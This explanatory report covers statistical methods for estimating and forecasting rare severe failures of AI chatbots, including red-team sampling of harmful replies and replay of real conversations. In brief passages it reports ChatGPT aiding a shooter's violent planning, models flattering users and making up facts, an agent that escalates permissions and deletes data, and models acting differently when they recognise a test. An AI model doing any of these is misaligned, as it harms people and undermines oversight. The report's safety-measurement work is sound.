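A developer usually has some idea of the miss rate before the first incident. Bayesian updating combines that prior belief with the data. Let λ be the number of severe misses per million requests, and describe the prior belief with a Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

and whose mean is a/b. If misses occur independently at a constant rate, the number of misses k in T million requests follows a Poisson distribution, with a probability proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives

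λ^(a + k − 1) × e^(−(b + T)λ),

which is another Gamma distribution, with mean (a + k)/(b + T). The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of a misses in b million requests.

The table shows the estimated number of severe misses per million requests for two invented priors.

| Prior | Before any data | No misses in 10 million requests | 2 misses in 10 million | 20 misses in 100 million |
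|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, Gamma(1, 1) | 1 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Confident, Gamma(1, 100) | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.105 |

After 10 million requests with either no misses or two, the two estimates still differ tenfold. The confident prior has as much weight as 100 million requests, so the data barely change it. After 20 misses in 100 million requests, the estimates differ only by a factor of two. A developer with the confident prior should start to doubt it after two misses in 10 million requests, because under that prior the chance of two or more was only 0.8%.

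A prior that treats all rates as equally plausible (a = 1, b = 0) gives the same upper limit after a clean record as the rule of three, 3/T. It also gives a simple forecast. After T million requests without a miss, the chance of getting through the next S million without one is

T / (T + S).

A service that has handled 10 million requests without a severe miss therefore has a 50% chance of handling the next 10 million without one, but only a 1% chance of handling the next billion without one.

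### The argument from software reliability

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone cannot establish an extremely low failure rate. With no other evidence, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The standard for the most critical aircraft software was about one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

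Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They added that running several versions of a program doesn't solve the problem, because at such low failure rates testers can't confirm that the versions fail independently.

One reply is that testing a language model is much cheaper than flying an aircraft. A developer can run three million prompts in parallel, and if none is a miss, that would be good evidence that the miss rate is below one in a million. But the prompts would have to be varied and realistic, and the grader's error rate would have to be even lower than the miss rate being tested.

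Another reply is that developers have evidence besides their test results, such as how the safeguards work and how similar ones have performed. Littlewood and Strigini considered such evidence useful but too weak to support claims of one failure in a billion hours. In the Gamma model, this evidence would have to justify a prior equivalent to observing hundreds of millions of requests.

But a developer may not need such a low rate if the miss rate counts only severe requests instead of all traffic. Suppose a service receives 1,000 severe requests a year. A miss probability of one in 1,000 would mean an average of one severe miss a year, and about 3,000 clean tests on severe requests could support that claim. If the developer can accept only one severe miss in a century, it would need about 300,000 clean tests. The next section covers methods that may lower these numbers.

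Experience in use also accumulates much faster for a popular chatbot than for an aircraft. But it comes only after users have been exposed to the risk, and an update can make the old record a poor guide to the new system.

### Incidents that nobody reports

An incident enters the record only if someone notices and reports it. If each severe miss becomes known with probability d, the expected number of known misses in T million requests is dλT. When there are no known misses, the upper limit becomes

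95% upper limit on λ ≈ 3 / (dT).

If only one miss in ten becomes known, the upper limit on the miss rate is ten times as high as the rule of three gives. The count of known incidents alone can't separate the miss rate from the chance of detection. Two known incidents could result from two misses that were both detected, or from 200 misses of which 1% were detected.

A user who gets help with a crime has good reason not to report it, so detection often depends on the company. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. When reviewers are fully occupied, the number of cases they find may stay the same even if dangerous conversations double.

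Other cases come to light after an attack. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers a Mother Jones investigation which found that the Tumbler Ridge school shooter had explored ideas of mass violence with ChatGPT for months. Journalists are much less likely to investigate a similar conversation when no attack follows, so publicly known cases probably overrepresent those that ended in violence.

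### Counts without a denominator

OpenAI disclosed on October 30, 2026, that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which countries were involved, or how many cases led to charges.

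The figure shows that OpenAI found more than 200 cases it considered serious enough to refer, which gives some idea of the workload. These are cases that OpenAI caught, so the figure doesn't count misses. A higher number next quarter could mean more planned violence, more users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral. A referral also doesn't confirm that someone was planning an attack. In one case that OpenAI cited as evidence that its referrals are valuable, Brazilian authorities held a man for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty.

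Even a large count can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. But according to an earlier OpenAI report, the company may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, so the number of incidents may be much lower.

A company could estimate how many cases it overlooks by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose its classifiers find 200 dangerous users, police investigations separately find 50, and ten people are on both lists. The classifiers caught ten of the 50 that police found, or 20%, which suggests that the 200 they found are about 20% of a total of 1,000. This method, called capture–recapture, assumes the two lists are independent. If both tend to find the most obvious cases, the true total is higher.

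OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, one critic asks how many chats the company flags and reviews each day, how many people review them and how long each review takes. Outsiders could use those numbers to help judge how much the reviewers could be overlooking, but they couldn't get the miss rate from them.

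### An outside test of alerts to parents

Outsiders can get a denominator by testing a live service themselves. Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families, tested the protections that OpenAI launched for teenagers in August 2026. One of these protections alerts a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's when ChatGPT detects a serious risk.

In *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent account. Posing as teenagers, they spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for between a few minutes and an hour. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

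If there were at least 13 independent tries, the chance of an alert in such a conversation is below about 21%, with 95% confidence. But the testers used only four fictional teenagers. If all accounts with the same character would get the same result, there were only four independent tries, and the limit rises to 53%.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the result, saying most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. The company told the testers that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. The testers found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but they didn't publish the numbers and stood by their interpretation. If only five accounts had been linked for long enough, the limit would be 45%, even if all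 five were independent.

The testers did receive four alerts in a separate test, which ran for weeks on two other accounts. Those accounts sent 792 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to call for crisis resources. The alert rate was 0.5% per prompt, but both accounts triggered at least one alert. Neither figure is the chance that a parent hears about a crisis, because one alert can cover many prompts and both accounts discussed many crises. Two alerts came within an hour of the relevant conversation, and the other two came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure.

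The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history more than on the severity of a single conversation. That would explain the results, but the new accounts were also free while the two older ones were paid, and some of the new accounts hadn't been linked for long enough.

The same assessment gives stronger evidence about a more common failure. After the launch, ChatGPT offered no hotline, professional or medical resource in 26% of its replies to 201 prompts that called for one. If the prompts were independent, the exact 95% interval for that failure rate is about 20% to 33%. The rate before the launch was 23%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

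## How can very rare misses be measured with a limited number of tests?

A tester can measure rare misses with fewer tests by making them more common during testing and then correcting for the change. In favourable cases, this cuts the number of tests tenfold or much more. But these methods can fail without warning, often giving an estimate that is far too low or exactly zero. For harmful replies from chat models, published checks stop at probabilities of about one in 10,000, so estimates below that are largely untested.

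### The cost of plain sampling

In plain sampling, the tester estimates a miss probability p as the share of harmful replies in n tries. If the tries are independent, the standard error as a share of p is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np).

If each reply has probability p of being harmful, n replies will contain np harmful ones on average. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 harmful replies. If p is one in 10,000, that means collecting a million replies. If p is one in a billion, it means collecting about 100 billion, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026).

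Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 replies per query, but even that many give imprecise estimates of small probabilities. If ten of the replies to a query were harmful, the estimated rate would be 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Whether a miss occurs also depends on chance, both in which request arrives and in which reply the model samples. Most methods for rare events measure only one of these two sources.

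### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester samples replies from a different model, the "proposal", which produces the event more often. Each harmful reply then counts for less, depending on how much more likely the proposal was to write it. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes reply x, let Q(x) be the same for the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

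p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x),

summed over all possible replies. The last expression is an average over the proposal's replies, so the tester can estimate it from k of them:

estimate of p = (1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the reply's weight. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

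Suppose a model can give only two harmful replies to a request, A and B, with a total probability of one in 10,000. The table shows two proposals that each produce a harmful reply about 20% of the time.

| Harmful reply | Original model | Even proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00002 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.00008 | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 8 |

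The even proposal makes both harmful replies 2,000 times as likely. About 100 of its 500 replies will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct. Its relative error is about 9%, and plain sampling would need more than a million replies to match that. With only 500 replies from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

Angell and colleagues used less safe versions of five open models as proposals for importance sampling and tested them on the 313 harmful queries from their earlier experiment. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also measured how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in reply to harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate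 as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for the rarer fault.

The comparison on harmful queries left out every query for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful reply. The smallest reference value was therefore one in 10,000, from a single harmful reply. The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, given in an earlier section, is 20 million times smaller and may be right, but plain sampling can't confirm it.

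The method needs access to the model's weights, both to make the proposal and to calculate the probability of each reply. Developers have this access, but outsiders who test a commercial service normally don't. The method also covers only the randomness in replies to one fixed request. The experiments used single replies from models that don't reason before they answer.

Grading errors can distort the estimate more here than in plain sampling. In the example, the even proposal's harmless replies have an average weight of about 1.25. Wrongly flagging one of them adds about 1.25/500 = 0.0025 to the estimate, or 25 times the true probability. People can catch these errors by reading every flagged reply, which takes little time in a sample of 500.

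### When a few samples carry most of the weight

The lopsided proposal often produces A, but it produces B less often than the original model, and B accounts for 80% of the true probability. In about 199 out of 200 tests, the 500 replies include no B, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the remaining test, a single B with a weight of 8 raises the estimate to 1.6%, or 160 times the true value. The estimates average to the true value over many tests, even though almost every individual estimate is badly wrong.

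Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the causes of error. If a share r of the proposal's replies show the event, then

(relative error)² = (1 − r + D) / (rk),

where D measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different harmful replies. D is zero if it raises them all by the same factor. Plain sampling is the case where r = p and D = 0. In the example, D is about 12,800 for the lopsided proposal, and the relative error with 500 samples is about 1,130%, compared with 447% for plain sampling. A bad proposal is therefore worse than none.

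Long replies make uneven weights more likely, because a reply's weight is the product of one probability ratio for each token. If the original model makes each of 300 tokens 2% more likely than the proposal does, the weight is 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380.

Testers often look for this problem by calculating an effective sample size from the weights of the harmful replies:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

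The effective sample size is 100 when a hundred samples have equal weights, and close to 1 when one weight dominates. But with the lopsided proposal, most tests contain about 100 copies of A, all with the same weight, so the effective sample size is a perfect 100 even though the estimate is five times too low. It drops to about 1 only in the rare test that includes B. Yang and colleagues warn that this measure can't show whether a proposal covers kinds of failure that have not yet appeared in its samples.

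An estimate of zero is just as hard to interpret. If none of 500 replies from a proposal is harmful, the rule of three puts the proposal's own rate of harm below 0.6%. This bound doesn't apply to the original model's rate, because the proposal may not produce the harmful replies that the original would.

Yang and colleagues try to prevent lopsided proposals by adjusting the proposal over many rounds. Each round makes the event more frequent but penalises departures from the original model, and the penalty grows when the weights become too uneven. They tested this on more than 300 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text. For events of this kind with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for training the proposal.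 With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events rarer than 10⁻⁷.

Checking such tiny probabilities was possible because a model calculates the probability of every possible next token as it writes. Adding up a token's probability at each step until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of how often it appears, even from texts that never contain it. For the rarest events, these reference values had errors of about 1%. This method doesn't work for harmful advice, because a grader has to judge the finished reply. The experiment shows that importance sampling can work at one in a billion, but not that it would work for harmful replies.

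Harm also makes the proposal harder to train. Training needs a smooth signal that rises as the event becomes more likely and covers every important form of the event. The paper's example is an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. Rewarding all delete commands wastes some samples on harmless attempts, but a narrower signal that omits some ways of deleting data is more dangerous because it could skew the proposal and make the estimate far too low.

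### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Splitting methods rely on a score that shows how close a case comes to the event. They set several levels of this score and write the small probability as a product of larger ones. If one case in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, one in ten of those reaches the third, and three in ten of those reach the target, then

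p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003.

The tester starts with 1,000 random prompts and sets the first level at the score that the top 100 reach. The tester then makes small random changes to those 100 to produce 900 new ones. An acceptance rule rejects changes that bring a prompt's score below the level, and keeps the remaining prompts about as common relative to each other as in ordinary sampling. After two more rounds, the tester counts how many of the last 1,000 prompts reach the target.

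The procedure takes 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 queries. If the prompts in each round were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need about 114,000 queries to match it. In practice, the error is larger because the altered prompts resemble the ones they came from.

Engineers have used a version of this method, subset simulation, since 2001 to estimate small failure probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, adapted it into a tool called RareTrap, which needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. They used it to measure runaway output, where a prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens and so wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. In the last round, 33.5% of prompts reached the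 target, so the estimate was

0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.000335,

from 3,700 queries. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 queries.

In each of four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the plain sample's 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy for much smaller probabilities. They report that RareTrap can work with as few as 200 queries, but only for events that at least 10% of prompts trigger, where plain sampling is enough.

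RareTrap's main weakness is that its prompts are unrealistic. Each one consists of 40 tokens chosen at random through a map of a small "surrogate" model's vocabulary. Changing the surrogate can change the result by up to a factor of 100. Nemotron Nano 9B produced runaway output for 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but for only 0.93% of those built from a Qwen model's. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which also suggests they look little like normal traffic. Eshra and colleagues present the figures as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often runaway output occurs in use.

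RareTrap mainly covers randomness in inputs. The open models in the study always gave the same reply to the same prompt, but the commercial ones sampled their replies, so the estimates for commercial models include randomness in both inputs and replies.

Harmful content poses a further problem because it lacks a gradual score like reply length. Suppose 99% of replies to harmful requests are refusals that score zero. The top 10% then includes many refusals, so the first level is zero. Every reply already reaches that level, so the method can't make progress. Such ties are more common when a grader has few possible scores. The StrongREJECT grader that Angell and colleagues used has only five possible scores. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates.

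### Splitting unfinished replies

A model's internal activations can show signs of harm before its text does. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses these signs to choose which unfinished replies to focus on. The method comes from physics, where researchers have used it since 1996 to simulate rare events such as proteins binding to each other.

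Suppose a model starts 100 replies to the same request, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few words, 98 look like refusals and two look as if they might comply. The tester then continues 50 copies of the two that might comply and 50 of the others. The first 50 copies share the two replies' total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five of these copies end in harmful replies and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a harmful reply is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The original model writes all the text and the total weight stays the same, so the estimate is right on average however the tester groups the replies.

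Poor grouping can still make the estimate very noisy. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The best of several versions of the method was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. A version guided only by the toxicity score was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, probably because the first few words rarely show whether a story will turn toxic.

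Importance sampling did less well in the same test. With 14,336 samples per run, the method of Angell and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ between runs, while plain sampling would have had about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. A competitor ran this test on a very small model, but it shows that a tenfold gain isn't guaranteed. Even the best weighted ensemble had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability it was measuring. The reference value was also uncertain by about 28%, because it came from only 13 toxic stories in about a million.

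Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 samples per run. The table shows average estimates over five runs.

| Type of request | Plain sampling, 10,000 replies | Weighted ensemble | Method of Angell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.79% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.13% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% |

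The weighted ensemble came closest in all three cases, but these events aren't very rare. For disinformation, an estimate from 1,024 plain samples would have had a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, roughly the same as the spread between the ensemble's runs. A third method, which learns to steer the model towards the event as it writes, returned zero for illegal goods in all five runs.

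Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. In another story experiment, lowering the toxicity threshold raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. When Liu and colleagues reused the old samples, one version of their method estimated the new probability at 2.85 × 10⁻⁴. Importance sampling estimated it at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ because its proposal distribution concentrated on stories that met the old definition. A developer who revises a policy or replaces a grader could therefore reuse samples from an ensemble more safely than samples from importance sampling.

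Like importance sampling, this method measures only the randomness in replies to one request. The best versions need access to the model's activations. A version guided by a grader's score doesn't need that access, but still needs a service that can continue an unfinished reply.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

Research on very rare outputs of language models largely began with a 2024 paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely next one. The model always picks the most likely token, so only the inputs are random.

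Their importance-sampling methods search for inputs that trigger the token. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds none, so the estimate is zero. They also proposed a method that separates each of the model's activations into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. This turns n activations into n² artificial ones, which avoids zero estimates. But the method treats the two parts as independent, and it tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest tokens.

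Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the activations instead. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. It rises gradually and reaches zero when the target becomes the most likely token. They tested the method on models with one, two and four layers and on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

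The better method depends on which errors matter most. If tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates count as equally bad, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the two-layer model. If underestimates count as much worse, Wu and Hilton's method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about severe misses may reasonably prefer overestimates.

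Comparing methods is also difficult when some return zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for a zero estimate, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead use a measure that gives a zero estimate a large but finite penalty. The reference values for the true probabilities are themselves estimates from 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times.

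Activation-space splitting needs full access to the model, and it may find activations that no real text would produce. It also samples activations from a simplified statistical model of the real ones, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some of the method's worst underestimates to that model's poor fit at the extremes. The inputs are strings of unrelated tokens, and the rare event is a single next token, which is far simpler than a harmful reply.

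### How many tries until an unsafe reply?

A tester may only need to know how many times a user can repeat a prompt before an unsafe reply becomes likely. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, define T as the number of tries up to and including the first reply that an automatic classifier labels unsafe. If the replies are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, then

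P(T ≥ L) = (1 − p)^(L − 1).

If each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe reply takes 10,000 replies to appear on average. But it often appears much earlier, so the number of replies it takes can be guaranteed with 90% probability only to be at least about 1,050.

Many prompts produce no unsafe reply within the testing budget. For these prompts, T, the number of replies sampled up to and including the first unsafe one, is unknown but must be larger than the number sampled. Davidov and colleagues treat these prompts the way medical researchers treat patients who are still alive at the end of a trial.

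Their method trains a model to predict a lower bound on T from the prompt alone, then checks the bounds on other prompts. Suppose the predicted bound is 500 for each of 1,000 prompts, but the tester can afford 500 replies for only 100 of them, chosen at random. Each of the 100 then stands for ten prompts. If eight of them produce an unsafe reply before the 500th try, the estimated failure rate is

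8 × 10 / 1,000 = 8%.

That rate is within the 10% limit, so the bounds pass. If it were above the limit, the tester would lower the bounds and check again.

This approach accounts for randomness in both prompts and replies, and it needs only the replies and a classifier. Replies to the same prompt don't have to be independent, so it can in principle apply to an attacker who learns from earlier tries. But the tester must set the maximum number of replies for each prompt before seeing any of them. Davidov and colleagues tested it on toxic language from Llama 3.2, so their results don't show how well it works for dangerous instructions.

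The guarantee applies to a share of prompts, so a 90% bound may fail for every severe request if severe requests make up less than 10% of the total. It also allows some slack. With n prompts in the check, a largest weight of γ and a chance δ that the guarantee fails,

slack = √[(2γ² + 5) / n × ln(1/δ)].

In the example above, with γ = 10 and δ = 10%, the slack is 69 percentage points, so the bounds are formally guaranteed to hold for only 21% of prompts. They may hold for many more in practice, but cutting the slack to five points would take about 190,000 prompts.

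The method requires long runs too, because a prompt can help test a bound only if the tester is prepared to sample at least as many replies as the bound. When p is one in a million, the 90% bound is about 105,000 replies.

### From one request to a whole service

The methods differ in what they measure, so a tester has to choose one that fits the question.

| Method | Source of randomness | Access needed | Tested on |
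|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | Replies | Weights | Harmful replies, flattery, made-up facts |
| Iterative proposals, Yang and colleagues | Replies | Weights | Chosen tokens, profanity |
| Weighted ensemble, Liu and colleagues | Replies | Activations, or a way to continue unfinished replies | Toxic stories, harmful replies |
| RareTrap, Eshra and colleagues | Prompts, and sometimes replies | Queries only | Runaway and repetitive output |
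| Activation-space splitting, Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | Weights and activations | Single tokens |
| Bounds on tries, Davidov and colleagues | Prompts and replies | Replies and a classifier | Toxic language |

A developer can estimate the miss rate for a whole service by averaging the estimated miss probabilities of a random sample of real harmful requests. This average is unreliable if a few requests account for most of the misses. Suppose one harmful request in 1,000 has a 10% chance of being missed and the others are never missed, so the overall miss rate is one in 10,000. A random sample of 313 requests would have a 73% chance of containing none of the requests that can be missed. In that case, the estimated rate would be zero, however precisely the developer had measured each request.

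Splitting over prompts could find the weak requests more efficiently, but it would need a way to generate realistic requests. Angell and colleagues suggest modeling what ordinary users ask. They also use their estimates to predict the worst case among new queries, a kind of forecast the next section covers. Neither approach would estimate an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker doesn't choose requests at random and can keep using any wording that works.

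## Do forecasts made before release match what happens in use?

Forecasts of fairly common misbehaviour have typically come within a factor of two of the rates measured after release. There is much less evidence on forecasts of rare, severe misses. Researchers have tried two approaches. One measures how likely each request in a small test is to produce a miss, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to a much larger number of requests. The other replays real conversations with a new model before its release and counts how often the model misbehaves.

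### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Suppose a developer measures the miss probabilities of 1,000 harmful requests and finds a maximum of one in 10,000. If users later send 100,000 requests of the same kind, the maximum will probably be higher. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, which Anthropic researchers and others published in February 2025, describes a way to forecast how much higher.

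The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three distributions. The researchers convert each miss probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises, and assume that the highest scores follow one of the three, the Gumbel distribution. If its location is μ and its spread is β, the share of requests that score above a high value ψ is

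1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β).

Among n requests, the highest score is roughly the level that a share 1/n of all requests exceed. Setting the share to 1/n and taking logarithms gives

ψ(n) = μ + β ln n, or equivalently −ln p(n) = e^(−μ) × n^(−β).

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore divides −ln p by the same factor, so a plot of −ln p against the number of requests is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In the invented example below, the developer has tested 1,000 requests. The developer uses the tenth-highest miss probability to estimate the worst of 100 requests, and the highest to estimate the worst of 1,000.

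| Number of requests | −ln p | Highest miss probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 | 0.000001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.3 | 10% | Forecast |

The value of −ln p halves from the first row to the second, so the forecast halves it again for each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst of 100,000 requests should then get through about one time in ten, although no request in the test got through more than once in 10,000 tries.

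The researchers fit the line to only the ten highest scores, so a few unusual requests can change the forecast a lot. They chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with the steady improvement of language models during training. That analogy is a reason to try the distribution, but it doesn't prove that the distribution fits.

### How accurate is the extrapolation?

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and the base versions Anthropic had made them from.

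Measuring 100,000 miss probabilities by repeated sampling would have taken a great deal of compute. The researchers instead calculated the probability that the model would reply with one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes a single pass through the model. Their forecasts fit a line to the highest scores, and they compared these with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

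| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the new requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one such reply, with one try per request | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row uses the probability of a key word in the sentence rather than the whole sentence. The method beat the baseline throughout, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, and some forecasts were much worse. The researchers report that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so its errors were more often cautious overestimates.

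The fixed sentence is also a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies to each request and counted those that contained the key word. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47, or a factor of three, when assuming that the highest probability in the test would remain the highest.

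That is a better measure of harm and a more accurate forecast, but the task was easier. The check used at most 500 replies per request, so it could only detect probabilities above roughly one in 500, and it extrapolated to no more than 10,000 requests. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would require a factor of one million. Each experiment also drew its test requests and later requests from the same source, and none included attackers who adapt to the model.

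### Predicting held-out requests without a curve

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from estimates of actual harmful replies, which they obtained by importance sampling. They asked how likely it is that at least one of n new requests has a miss probability above a level τ. If F(τ) is the share of test requests at or below that level, then

chance = 1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1% of test requests are above τ, for example, 100 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one that is.

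They used 30% of their 7,725 rewritten queries to predict the other 70%, and report that the predictions were reliable at different levels of τ. This was easier than forecasting real use, because they appear to have split the rewrites at random. Each query had 25 rewrites, so nearly every held-out rewrite would have had others from the same query in the 30% used for prediction. The formula also can't extrapolate. When τ is above the highest miss probability in the test, F(τ) is 1, so the predicted chance of exceeding τ is zero however many new requests arrive. A developer worried about something worse than anything in the test still needs a fitted curve.

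### Replaying real conversations

Both of these methods require a realistic sample of requests. OpenAI has one in its records of past use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses these records to forecast a new model's behaviour.

Each test starts with a user's message picked at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Everything after that message is deleted, and the new model writes the next reply. A grader model then labels the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine are faults such as lying about tool use. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the share with that label is the outcome.

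The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the outcomes can't have influenced the new forecasts.

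Replay also reduces a common problem with safety tests, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the cases in every conventional test.

### What the replay predicted well and badly

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with "Challenging Prompts", a set of past conversations in which models had misbehaved. OpenAI uses this set in its safety documents. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the right direction in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

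That comparison is encouraging but small. Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, though the replay got all four right. Challenging Prompts made six errors, but three were ties, where it predicted no change because it found no extremist content from any version. A developer also doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

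The forecast rates were close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome.

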